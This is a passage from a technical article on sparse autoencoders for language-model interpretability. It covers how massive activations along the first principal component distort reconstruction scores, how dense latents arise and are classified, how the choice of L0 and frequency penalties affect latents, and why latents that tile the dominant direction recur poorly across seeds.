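| Qwen-Scope, filtered | Qwen3-8B | 1.03 | 1.03–1.09 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | Qwen3-8B | 98.8 | 4–220 |

For most of these suites, the published kind of score is close to the content score, as long as evaluation uses the same token rules and preprocessing as training. In Gemma Scope, however, the ratio of content FVU to total FVU is higher in the middle layers than the median. It is 1.25 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 1.56 in layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. One SAE from the latter layer has a total FVU of 0.18 and a content FVU of 0.28.

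Gemma Scope 2 also excludes special tokens, yet its median ratio implies that PC1 still holds about half of the variance in Gemma-3-1B. As a result, total FVU and content FVU can rank SAEs from different suites differently. In layer 13 of Gemma-3-1B, an SAE with about 65,000 latents and 60 active per token has a total FVU of 0.113, compared with 0.177 for a similar SAE with 74 active in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. By content FVU, the Gemma-2-2B SAE is slightly better, at 0.220 compared with 0.248. The SAEs were trained on different models, so neither comparison settles which training method is better.

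Comparing scores is more misleading when one includes BOS and the other doesn't. In layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs have a total FVU of 0.0083, while Llama Scope's SAE with about 131,000 latents has 0.318. That is a 38-fold difference, but the content FVUs are 0.255 and 0.325. The remaining gap isn't evidence of a better method, because Delisle and Tan's SAEs also used 64 latents per token instead of about 35 and were trained on Wikipedia text, like the text in the test.

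### How context length changes the score

The Pythia result in the table depends heavily on context length. Delisle and Tan tested one released SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents and a k of 32, on contexts of three lengths:

| Tokens per context | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 88% | 0.024 | 0.194 | 8.1 |
| 512 | 67% | 0.063 | 0.189 | 3.0 |
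| 2,049 | 33% | 0.119 | 0.178 | 1.5 |

Total FVU became five times worse as the contexts grew, although content FVU improved slightly. Pythia's median ratio of 1.49 in the comparison of released SAEs corresponds to the longest contexts. At 128 tokens, the length used for the other suites, Pythia's ratio would be 8.1, higher than for any suite except unfiltered Qwen-Scope.

A nearly fixed number of spikes per context would explain this. By the running example's formula, the ratio w1/(1 − w1) is proportional to the share of tokens that are spikes. If every context contains the same number of spikes, making contexts four times longer should divide the ratio by four. In Pythia, the ratio fell from 7.1 to 2.0 and then to 0.49 with each fourfold increase, close to the prediction both times. With the first position dropped, PC1's share still fell from 80% to 55% between 128 and 512 tokens.

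The largest understatement factors therefore apply to short texts. Delisle and Tan's main tests used Wikipedia paragraphs cut off at 128 tokens, with an average length of about 77 tokens for GPT-2. If the number of spikes per context stayed the same in 1,024-token contexts, PC1's share of the variance in GPT-2 would be about 70%, and the factor would fall from 32 to about 3. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the factor would fall from 892 to about 70, still large enough to make total FVU nearly useless.

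These are extrapolations, but results from a smaller change in paragraph length in GPT-2 support them. Raising the cutoff to 512 tokens lengthened the average paragraph by 31% and lowered the ratio w1/(1 − w1) by 26%, close to the 24% the formula predicts.

Short contexts therefore make an SAE look better than it is and exaggerate the amount of variance along PC1. Gao and colleagues used 64-token contexts throughout, where first tokens are especially common, but their normalisation kept those tokens from dominating the score. Lieberum and colleagues evaluated on sequences of 1,024 tokens.

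Short contexts also give early positions more weight. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction loss rose quickly from near zero over the first few tokens and then levelled off, even with special tokens excluded. Pythia's content FVU moved slightly the other way, so this effect is probably small compared with the effect of the spikes.

### Removing the spikes from a vision model

A vision transformer is a useful control because researchers can remove its spikes without discarding any image patches from the evaluation. These models divide an image into patches and process each one as a token. Darcet and colleagues found that some background patches get very large norms because the model reuses them for internal computation. They added register tokens, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image, to give the model another place to store the results of that computation.

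Delisle and Tan trained BatchTopK SAEs on patch activations from DINOv2-base, with 6,144 latents and an average of 32 active per patch. They compared the ordinary model with a version pretrained with four registers. They also tried redirecting the output of selected neurons from the patches to an added register, which requires no retraining.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Largest norm / median norm | Total FVU | Content FVU |
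|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 96% | 57 | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Added register, 2 neurons redirected | 76% | 19 | 0.085 | 0.349 |
| Added register, 50 neurons redirected | 4% | 2.3 | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Pretrained with registers | 4% | 1.7 | 0.428 | 0.441 |

Pretraining with registers made the SAE's total FVU 33 times higher but its content FVU only 1.3 times higher. Redirecting 50 neurons gave nearly the same result without changing the model's weights, so differences in pretraining can't explain it. Almost all of the increase in total FVU came from losing a large amount of variance that was easy to reconstruct.

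The remaining rise in content FVU may have a similar cause. High-norm patches can also have large, predictable components outside PC1, and removing these would make the remaining variance harder to explain. Delisle and Tan trained on patches from only 512 images, so the exact scores may not carry over to larger SAEs. But the contrast is far too large to be noise, since the standard deviations between training runs were below 0.003.

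### What the spliced loss adds

Measuring the rise in cross-entropy after splicing the reconstruction into the model requires no choice of variance. This measure weights each error by its effect on the model's predictions, so it can reveal when a small error changes them a lot or a large error barely changes them. Lieberum and colleagues used it as their primary measure and FVU as their secondary one.

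Within one layer, normalised squared error and the rise in cross-entropy often agree. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law relating them when they changed the number of latents and kept L0 fixed. But the relationship depended on the SAE's design. At the same squared error and L0, TopK SAEs harmed the model's predictions less than the alternatives.

Neither total FVU nor content FVU predicts splice cost across models. In Delisle and Tan's nine models, the rank correlation with splice cost is about −0.1 for total FVU and 0.15 for content FVU. Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU but the second-highest splice cost. Models differ in how sensitive they are to reconstruction errors, and content FVU can't measure that sensitivity.

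Lieberum and colleagues also found that SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on the outputs of attention or feed-forward blocks, although their FVUs were roughly similar. They suggest that each block contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in one block's output changes the whole vector only slightly. Increases in loss are therefore not directly comparable between SAEs spliced into different places in a model.

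Some papers convert the increase in loss from splicing in an SAE's reconstruction into a percentage of loss recovered, where setting the activation to zero counts as 0% recovery. Gao and colleagues argue that this baseline is far too easy to beat, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much. Their largest GPT-4 SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, yet GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

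Massive activations make this baseline even easier to beat, because zeroing the residual stream also destroys the attention sinks. Fixing PC1 at its mean raises the loss by 5.9 nats in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.8 nats in GPT-2. If that were the baseline instead, Delisle and Tan's SAEs would recover about 98% of the loss in Qwen and 90% in GPT-2, even though they raise the loss more in Qwen. The increase in nats, reported alongside the model's original loss, is harder to misread than this percentage.

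An SAE can also lose information without raising the spliced loss much, if that information has little effect on next-token prediction. Lieberum and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 to reconstruct activations from its chat version. The spliced loss rose little, and only slightly more than with SAEs trained on the chat model, but the base SAEs had a worse FVU. The researchers suggest that the chat model had learned some new features that barely affect next-token prediction. Reconstruction is therefore still worth measuring when the spliced loss rises little, since someone may want to study those features.

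### Whether PC1 counts as content

Calling everything outside PC1 "content" assumes that PC1 carries little information about the text. Delisle and Tan tested this assumption in several ways. In Pythia-1.4B, the correlation between a token's PC1 coefficient and its norm was above 0.999, even with first positions excluded, so the coefficient is almost the same as the norm.

They also trained classifiers to recognise sentiment, news topic and emotion from activations averaged over up to 64 tokens. In eight models, PC1 alone gave an average accuracy of 38–40%, where guessing among balanced classes would give about 35%. The full activations gave 79–86%, and removing PC1 changed that accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. But averaging could hide a signal about individual tokens, so this test only shows that PC1 carries little information about the topic or tone of a passage.

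A test on individual tokens gave a more mixed result. In Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 alone explained 32% of the variation in surprisal (how improbable the next token was under the model), compared with 19% for the activation without PC1 and 55% for the full activation. PC1 therefore holds information that is hard to read linearly from the rest. The likely reason is that PC1 identifies BOS, and the token after BOS is hard to predict because it has no context. Some random directions did as well as PC1, since spikes are so large that they have a noticeable component along most directions. In Pythia-1.4B, removing PC1 barely changed any of these predictions.

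Removing PC1 damages the model, so PC1 is not noise. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a fixed value for each position repaired only part of this damage, so the text may determine which tokens become spikes. A content FVU would not measure whether the SAE puts the spikes on the right tokens.

Content FVU is thus the better measure of how well an SAE describes ordinary variation between tokens, but it should accompany total FVU. In a layer without massive activations, PC1 may be meaningful, and projecting it out would then discard real content, although the two scores would be close because w1 would be small. In models with several independent spike directions, another component could still dominate the content score after PC1 is removed. This doesn't seem to happen in layer 6 of Pythia-160M, where the second component holds about 9% of the variance outside PC1.

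### What to report

Two reconstruction scores are comparable only if they refer to the same kind of activations and the same denominator. A paper or model card should therefore state:

- the studied model, the layer, and whether the activations come before or after normalisation;
- which tokens the SAE was trained and scored on, including the treatment of BOS and the exact norm cutoff, if there is one;
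- the context length, and whether each context holds one document or several joined together;
- whether the error is in raw or normalised units, and which saved numbers, such as token norms, help the reconstruction;
- whether the denominator is the variance or the squared norm, and which tokens supplied the mean;
- total FVU, content FVU and w1, all computed on the same tokens, along with L0;
- the rise in cross-entropy in nats, the model's original loss, and which positions kept their original activations.

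If an older paper reports only total FVU, a reader can estimate the content FVU by measuring w1 on the same kind of text and dividing the reported score by 1 − w1. Measuring w1 requires running the studied model, but not the SAE, on a few thousand tokens. The estimate is valid only if the SAE was trained on the spikes and reconstructs them well.

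## Latents that fire on most tokens

Most latents in an SAE fire on well under 1% of tokens, but a few fire on 10%, 50% or nearly all of them. A reconstruction score doesn't show this difference. Researchers call the frequently firing latents dense, usually with a cutoff of 10% of tokens.

A latent's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active, so the frequencies of all the latents add up to L0. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, the average frequency is 0.4%, and a latent at the cutoff fires about 26 times as often as the average. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAE has the same L0 but only 3,072 latents, so a latent at the cutoff fires only about five times as often as the average, and the same cutoff is less strict.

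Dense latents are hard to interpret because researchers work out what a latent represents by reading the passages where it fires, and those passages reveal little if it fires on a third of all tokens. Dense latents also take places that more specific latents could use. If a hundred latents each fire on at least 10% of tokens, they make up, on average, at least ten of the 64 latents active on each token.

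### Three origins

Some dense latents make up for a bias that is missing or in the wrong place. For example, Simon and colleagues found that when activations are uncentred, the latents best aligned with the mean fire on every token and act as the bias.

A badly placed bias has the same effect. In the running example, suppose b stays at the arithmetic mean, 30v. Every ordinary token then sits at −30 along v, and the SAE can correct this with a latent that points along −v and activates at 30 on 99% of tokens. If b had no component along v, the SAE wouldn't need that latent. The spikes need one latent in either case, but it fires on only 1% of tokens.

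Other latents are dense because the activations vary a lot along their direction. Suppose the component along a direction is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, and a latent fires when its pre-activation exceeds t. The latent then fires on a share Φ(−t/σ) of tokens. With t = 4 and σ = 10, that is 34%, even though the direction would hold less than 3% of the ordinary tokens' variance in the running example. With σ = 3, it is 9%. The variation has to occur on ordinary tokens, because a few spikes can also give a direction high variance without making the latent fire often.

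The remaining origin is a signal that the model uses on most tokens, such as the token's position in the current sentence. Such a signal also produces variance along its direction, so the last two origins overlap. They differ in whether later layers use the variation.

### Two latents for one direction

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study. It mainly covers the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, one per layer, each with about 16,000 latents. The researchers also trained their own TopK SAEs for some experiments.

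They found that most dense latents come in antipodal pairs, meaning two latents that point in nearly opposite directions. To identify these pairs, they gave each latent i the score

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(encᵢ, encⱼ) × cos(decᵢ, decⱼ)

where enc and dec are the latents' encoder and decoder weights. If both cosines are −1, the score is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers checked the cosines separately and found that scores near 1 occurred only when both were close to −1. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same pattern appeared in TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

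Pairs form because latent activations can't be negative. A latent with direction u can add any positive multiple of u to the reconstruction, but it can't subtract one. If a token's coefficient c along u can have either sign, the SAE needs two latents:

c·u = max(c, 0)·u + max(−c, 0)·(−u)

At most one of the two terms is nonzero on any token. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, also reports that the two latents in a pair never fire together. A single latent could replace the pair if the bias moved to the lowest value of c, but it would then fire on every token. With a pair, neither latent has to fire when c is close to zero.

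A count of dense latents can therefore overstate the number of dense directions by up to a factor of two.

Both papers also found dense latents that closely resemble the SAE's output bias. These latents may reproduce part of the mean. But if one latent adds to the bias and another subtracts from it, the pair would describe how tokens vary around the mean, which a constant bias can't do.

### Removing the dense directions

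Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether dense latents are just a product of training. If they are, a new SAE should develop them even when it is trained on activations that lack the original dense directions. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on a billion tokens of web text, using activations from layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each SAE, they found the subspace that its dense latents span, set the activations' component in that subspace to zero and trained a new SAE on the result. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by the same number of latents that weren't dense.

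At both sizes, the new SAE had far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control. It had "virtually no" dense latents according to the paper's introduction, but "much fewer" according to its results section, and no new ones formed according to the workshop abstract. Training the SAEs for longer didn't remove their dense latents, whose number stabilized within about 100,000 steps.

This is good evidence that the dense directions are a property of the activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses them. The control removed the directions of an equal number of latents, but probably much less variance, because latents that fire often tend to account for more of it. A fairer control would remove directions with the same total variance. The result is also compatible with latents that reproduce the mean, since removing the subspace removes any part of the mean that lies in it.

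The experiment also doesn't show that each dense latent corresponds to one feature. According to the workshop abstract, SAEs with different random seeds found the same dense subspace but different latents within it. To see why we'd expect this, suppose two signals are present on every token, with positive or negative values along perpendicular directions. A pair of latents for each signal reconstructs both exactly, with two latents active per token. If all four latents are rotated by 45 degrees within the plane, they still reconstruct both signals exactly, usually with two latents active. The error and L0 are the same, so training doesn't favor the original directions.

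If each signal were instead zero on 99% of tokens, the original directions would usually need one latent when a signal appeared, while the rotated ones would need two. Sparsity can therefore identify the directions of rare signals, but it provides little information about the directions of signals that are always present. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may span the model's dense features without lining up with them. They also suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and such mixtures would also disappear in the removal experiment.

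### What dense latents respond to

The same study sorts the dense latents in Gemma Scope into six classes, using an automatic test for each:

| Class | Criterion | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10; position in the text at all depths |
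| Context-binding | Steering switches the topic as intended more than 75% of the time | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | More than 20% of the encoder weight lies in ten directions that barely affect the output | 40% of dense latents at layer 25 |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses most share a first character | 20% of dense latents at layer 25 |
| Meaningful-word | An AUC above 0.75 for predicting when the latent fires from the type of word | Early layers |
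| PC1 | A cosine above 0.75 with PC1 | Usually one antipodal pair |

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues give exact shares only for layer 25, where nullspace and alphabet latents together make up about 60% of the dense latents if the two classes don't overlap. They explain less than half of the dense latents across all layers, so the unexplained share must be higher in other layers.

Position latents have the simplest interpretation. Activations from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each were projected onto the latents' decoder directions, and the projections were correlated with token position. Inserting extra newlines had little effect on the latents that track paragraph position, so they seem to follow content rather than formatting. Sentence and paragraph latents are hard to tell apart because newlines often follow full stops.

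Context-binding latents fire on long stretches of text, but the topic they track depends on the document. A pair from layer 12 switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. To test whether these latents affect what the model writes, the researchers steered completions towards each latent of a pair, at twice the activation it had reached earlier in the text. A language model then judged which latent's passages each completion resembled.

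Steering often changed the topic in the intended direction. For one pair from layer 13, 81.5% of the topic changes were in that direction. For the 11 pairs with the best results, the judge rated 2–5% of completions unclear when comparing them with passages from the same document, and 53–80% when comparing them with passages from other documents. Some of this gap is unsurprising because a completion usually stays close to its own document's topics. The researchers suggest that these directions track whichever idea is currently active, but they can't rule out a general property that is hard to describe.

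The evidence for nullspace latents is more direct. Before predicting the next token, Gemma normalises the final activation and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some directions hardly affect these scores but still add to the activation's norm. If an activation with norm 100 gains a component of 75 along such a direction, its norm rises to 125, and normalisation shrinks everything else by 20%. This moves the scores closer together and makes the prediction less certain.

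When the researchers removed latents' directions, some nullspace latents affected the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, much more than 50 randomly chosen latents did. The effect was much weaker when the researchers kept the normalisation factor fixed, as expected if these directions act through the norm. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, and the researchers speculate that these may carry the signal for attention sinks.

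Alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of tokens that start with a particular letter. Layer 25 has 114 of them, but only 21 are dense. A latent for the letter T fires on 16% of tokens, while one for words starting with "br" fires on 0.6%. The T latent may be dense only because its category is broad.

For meaningful-word latents, the researchers used about 200,000 tokens of text labelled by part of speech, and counted nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as meaningful words. This category predicted the firing of many dense latents in early layers with an AUC of about 0.8. Because both the category and the firing are yes-or-no variables, this means that the true positive and true negative rates average about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. The relationship is clear, but it leaves much of the latents' behaviour unexplained.

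Only one pair of dense latents, the PC1 pair, lay mainly within the first five principal components, which suggests that most dense latents don't just reconstruct the directions of greatest variance. The PC1 pair persisted at different dictionary sizes and values of L0. Variance can still contribute to the density of the other latents, since a direction outside the top five components can easily have enough variance to keep a latent active on a tenth of tokens.

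The dense subspaces also overlap between layers, even though Gemma Scope has a separate SAE for each layer. Layers 0–4 share one subspace and layers 10–22 share another, while the last few layers differ from both. Random sets of non-dense latents showed almost no overlap. This again suggests that the directions come from the residual stream rather than from the training of any one SAE.

### Changing the sparsity rule

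The method used to enforce sparsity also affects how many dense latents an SAE has. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs tend to have more than Gated SAEs, an earlier design that uses an L1 penalty. In the LessWrong discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers guessed that JumpReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty would not have this problem, but the team hadn't checked. The L1 version gave worse reconstructions at the same sparsity.

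Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different penalty in a research update in March 2025. The usual JumpReLU penalty is proportional to L0, which is the sum of the firing frequencies fᵢ. One latent that fires on 50% of tokens therefore costs as much as 50 latents that fire on 1% each. The new penalty is

λ Σ fᵢ (1 + fᵢ / f₀)

where f₀ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. With f₀ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the latent at 50% costs 3.0, while the 50 rare latents together cost 0.55.

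The team trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with f₀ at 0.1 or 0.01. The penalty removed most of the dense latents and, especially with f₀ at 0.1, left the firing frequencies of the other latents almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard penalty at the same L0, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

They also scored how well a language model's explanation of each latent predicted its activations. The new SAEs showed no clear benefit over standard JumpReLU SAEs in a plain average over latents, but they tended to score better when each latent was weighted by how often it fired. This weighting is reasonable because a few uninterpretable latents that fire constantly barely affect a plain average. However, it also favors SAEs with fewer dense latents, whether or not the latents that replace them describe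 the model better.

Smith and colleagues warn that the penalty may split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret. At f₀ = 0.1, replacing one latent that fires on 50% of tokens with ten that each fire on 5% reduces the penalty from 3.0 to 0.75, even if the ten have almost the same direction and divide the tokens arbitrarily. Smith and colleagues hadn't tested the new SAEs on tasks such as steering or probing, and they were unsure whether dense latents should be removed at all.

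*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, by Chen, Sheen and colleagues, controls firing frequencies through the biases instead. Their method, Group Bias Adaptation, adjusts each latent's encoder bias throughout training so that the latent fires neither too often nor too rarely, whereas Anthropic's 2025 recipe sets frequencies this way only at the start. Chen, Sheen and colleagues report that, on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, their method matches the best available trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and that its latents are more consistent across training runs than those of TopK. They also prove that a simpler version recovers the true features, but only for data in which every feature is sparse, so the proof doesn't apply to a signal that is present on every token.

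### Choosing L0

An L0 that is too low can distort latents under any of these rules. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show why with two perpendicular features and an SAE that can use only one latent per token. Suppose the features have equal strength m and sometimes appear together. If the first latent matches the first feature exactly, it leaves an error of m² whenever both are present. Turning the latent towards the second feature by a small amount ε lowers that error by about 2εm², and adds an error of only about ε²m² when the first feature appears alone. A small enough turn therefore always lowers the average error if the features ever occur together.

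The researchers confirmed this in synthetic data with 50 features, an average of 11 of which were active at once. With L0 at 11, the SAE learned every feature correctly. With L0 at 5, all the latents mixed several features, and those for the most frequent features were affected most. The mixed SAE still had a lower squared error (2.73) than an SAE with the true features and the same L0 (4.88). Starting training with L0 too high and then lowering it to 11 did no lasting harm, but an SAE that started with L0 too low never fully recovered.

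About 40 of these 50 features were active on more than 10% of inputs, so most of them would count as dense. An SAE can therefore learn a dense feature, as long as the feature is absent often enough for sparsity to identify its direction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a suitable L0 in real models by measuring the average absolute cosine between decoder directions, which rises when latents mix the same features. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing accuracy peaked near the same value. Many released SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measure is more useful for ruling out low L0 values than for finding the best one, because the average cosine can be almost flat at L0 values above the point where the sharp rise begins.

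Some dense latents in released SAEs could plausibly be mixtures that a higher L0 would separate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't report how many dense latents their SAEs had, and Sun, Stolfo and colleagues used a single L0 per layer for most of their analysis. Repeating the classification at several values of L0 would test this. Because average firing frequency rises with L0, the cutoff for counting a latent as dense would have to rise as well.

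### Telling the origins apart

For a given dictionary, a researcher can start by checking whether a dense latent's activation is nearly constant. A simple measure is

constant share = (E z)² / E z²

where z is the latent's activation and E averages over all tokens, including those where z is zero. The latent along −v in the running example has a constant share of 0.99. One half of an antipodal pair that encodes a normally distributed coefficient has a share of at most about 0.32. If the share is close to 1, the researcher can add the latent's average contribution to the output bias and delete the latent. If the error hardly changes, the latent was doing the bias's job. A new SAE that starts with its bias at the geometric median shouldn't need such a latent.

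One can test whether the model uses the variation along a direction by shuffling the coefficients along it between tokens and measuring how much the model's loss rises. Both latents of a pair should be treated together. Shuffling preserves the distribution of values, so any rise in loss comes from giving tokens the wrong values. If the loss rises no more than it does for other directions with about the same variance, variance is enough to explain why the latent is dense. For directions that work through the norm, repeating the test with the normalisation factor fixed would show how much of the effect depends on that factor.

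The proposed meaning of a latent also needs its own test. For example, if a latent tracks position in a sentence, moving its coefficient towards the value typical of long sentences should make a full stop more likely. The correlations for position latents don't show that this happens.

Finally, the researcher can train a second SAE with a different seed and compare both the individual dense latents and the subspaces they span. If only the subspace recurs, the directions of individual latents are arbitrary, and it is safer to interpret or steer with the whole subspace. A third SAE, trained with a frequency penalty, can help identify dense latents that are mixtures of sparse features. If rarer latents with distinct meanings replace a dense latent, it was probably a mixture. If the replacements have nearly parallel decoder directions and fire on similar text, the penalty has only split the dense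 latent.

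## One dominant direction split among many latents

Delisle and Tan compared SAEs trained with different seeds and found that, in most of the models where PC1 holds nearly all the variance, each SAE builds PC1 from a different set of latents. Removing any one of these latents damages the model's predictions unusually badly, so they fill the top of the rankings that researchers use to find important latents.

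### Two latents in place of one

Suppose an activation is av, where v is a unit vector and a is a positive number. A latent with decoder direction v reconstructs it exactly by firing at a. Two partly aligned latents can do equally well. Take any unit vector u at right angles to v and any angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, and let the two decoder directions be

d₁ = cos θ v + sin θ u

d₂ = cos θ v − sin θ u

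If both latents fire at a/(2 cos θ), their components along u cancel and their components along v add up to a. For a spike in the running example, a is 3,000. At θ = 60 degrees, each latent fires at 3,000 and contributes 1,500 along v, while one contributes +2,598 along u and the other −2,598.

An SAE can exactly reconstruct a signal along a direction v with one latent along v, or with two equally active latents at an angle θ to v, one tilted toward a perpendicular direction u and the other toward −u. The TopK loss is the same for both solutions, because TopK limits only how many latents fire. Every choice of u and θ gives another exact solution. If a second SAE tilts its latents by the same angle but along a direction perpendicular to both u and v, their cosine similarity with the first SAE's latents is only cos²θ, or 0.25 at 60 degrees. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls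 an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to yield nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. The TopK loss can't guarantee this even for a signal that lies along a single line.

The two solutions do differ in what happens when a researcher removes a latent:

| Latents removed from the pair | Squared error | Part of the error at right angles to v |
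|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | a² / (4 cos²θ) | a² tan²θ / 4 |
| Both | a² | 0 |

At 60 degrees, removing one latent causes as much squared error as removing both, and three quarters of the squared error from removing one lies along u, where the original activation had no component. At 80 degrees, removing one causes about eight times the squared error of removing both.

More than two latents can split a spike in the same way. Delisle and Tan define a latent's alignment as the squared cosine between its decoder direction and PC1. If 63 latents with an alignment of 0.05 divide a spike equally, each contributes about 48 along v and 207 perpendicular to it. Removing one leaves an error of 213, which is more than three times the norm of an ordinary token and almost entirely perpendicular to v. The number 63 is realistic, since about 63 of the 64 active latents had an alignment of at least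 0.01 on large-norm tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Why an L1 penalty favours the aligned latent

Suppose latents with unit-length decoder directions dⱼ and activations zⱼ ≥ 0 reconstruct x exactly, so that x = Σ zⱼdⱼ. Let e be the unit vector along x. Taking the dot product of both sides with e gives

‖x‖ = Σ zⱼ (e · dⱼ) ≤ Σ zⱼ

because no cosine exceeds 1. The two sides are equal only if every active latent points exactly along x. The activations therefore add up to at least ‖x‖, and only aligned latents reach that minimum. For the pair, the sum is a/cos θ, which is 6,000 at 60 degrees instead of 3,000. For the 63 latents, it is about 13,400. An L1 penalty charges for this difference and TopK doesn't.

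The proof depends on unit-length decoder directions. *Aligned Training* (2026) notes that an SAE could otherwise make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking its encoder weights and lengthening its decoder directions. Designers prevent this by rescaling the decoder directions after each step or by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

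Both arguments concern an isolated signal and an exact reconstruction. They don't show which solution training will find, or what happens when the same latents must also describe ordinary text.

### Matching latents across seeds

Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs per model, usually five, with different seeds. For each latent, they found the decoder direction in another SAE with the highest cosine similarity, and counted the latent as shared if that similarity was at least 0.7. Chance matches are negligible at this cutoff, since random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04.

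They measured a latent's importance by setting its activation to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and recording how much the model's cross-entropy rose. The table compares the 50 most important latents with all latents that fired on at least about one token in a thousand:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Shared, all latents | Shared, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% |
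| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49.0% | 13.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% |

In a tenth model, Llama-3.1-70B, the rates were 56% for all latents and 38% for the top 50, based on two seeds.

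In the Gemma models, important latents recur more often than others, as one would expect. But in the five most affected models, only 4–13% of the 50 most important latents recur, compared with 47–63% of all latents. This reversal is confined to the very top of the ranking, as the 300 most important latents in these five models recur more often than the dictionary as a whole. Across all latents, importance and reproducibility have a weak positive rank correlation of 0.11 to 0.19 in every model.

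The rate at which latents recur varies with their alignment. Latents with an alignment below 0.01 recur at the ordinary rate. Each model has between 38 and 106 latents with intermediate alignment, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Tiles make up about 1% of the latents, and at most 2.6% of them recur. Their share of the total importance is 2 to 66 times their share of the latents, with the lowest ratios in the Gemma models.

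Five of the ten dictionaries also contain one or two latents with an alignment of at least 0.6. These latents recur in every run, partly because PC1 alone contributes 0.6 to the cosine between two latents that have an alignment of 0.6 and point the same way along it. They therefore need little agreement elsewhere to reach 0.7. For two tiles with an alignment of 0.05, PC1 contributes only 0.05.

Comparing layers of the same model rules out differences between model families as the cause. In the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds 93% of the variance and 8% of the top 50 latents recur. In the last layer, PC1 holds 11% of the variance and 96% of the top 50 latents recur.

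The Llama models are harder to explain. PC1 is as dominant in Llama-3.1-8B as in GPT-2, but many more of Llama's top latents recur. Delisle and Tan point out that Llama's tiles fire almost exclusively on the BOS token. However, GPT-2's spikes are also nearly all in the first position, so this can't fully explain the difference.

### Testing for cancellation

If tiles work like the latents in the construction, removing one should do harm mainly because the others' components outside PC1 are no longer cancelled. Delisle and Tan split each top-50 latent's contribution into a part along PC1 and a part outside it, and removed them separately. In GPT-2, the effects of removing the 50 latents one at a time add up to 4.83 nats per prediction. Removing only the parts outside PC1 gives 4.71, and removing only the parts along PC1 gives 0.06. The parts outside PC1 also account for 88–100% of the damage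 in Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

The damage evidently doesn't come from weakening PC1, but this test can't establish cancellation. A tile with an alignment of 0.05 has 95% of its squared length outside PC1, so we would expect most of its effect to come from that part even without cancellation. The percentages are similar in the Gemma models, which have no reversal.

Delisle and Tan got better evidence by adding up the outside parts. In each model, they took a group of latents with unusually high alignment, added up the squared lengths of their outside parts, and divided the total by the squared length of the parts' sum. This ratio is higher when more of the parts cancel. It was between 0.89 and 0.99 for random groups of latents, so hardly anything cancelled, but it ranged from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B for the aligned groups.

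Removing a whole group at once should then leave little error outside PC1, as removing both latents does in the construction. In Qwen, removing the parts of all 141 latents in the group that lie outside PC1 raised the loss by 0.7 nats, while removing their parts along PC1 raised it by 6.1. In GPT-2, removing the 455 best-aligned latents together raised the loss by 2.4 nats, half the summed increase from removing the top 50 one at a time.

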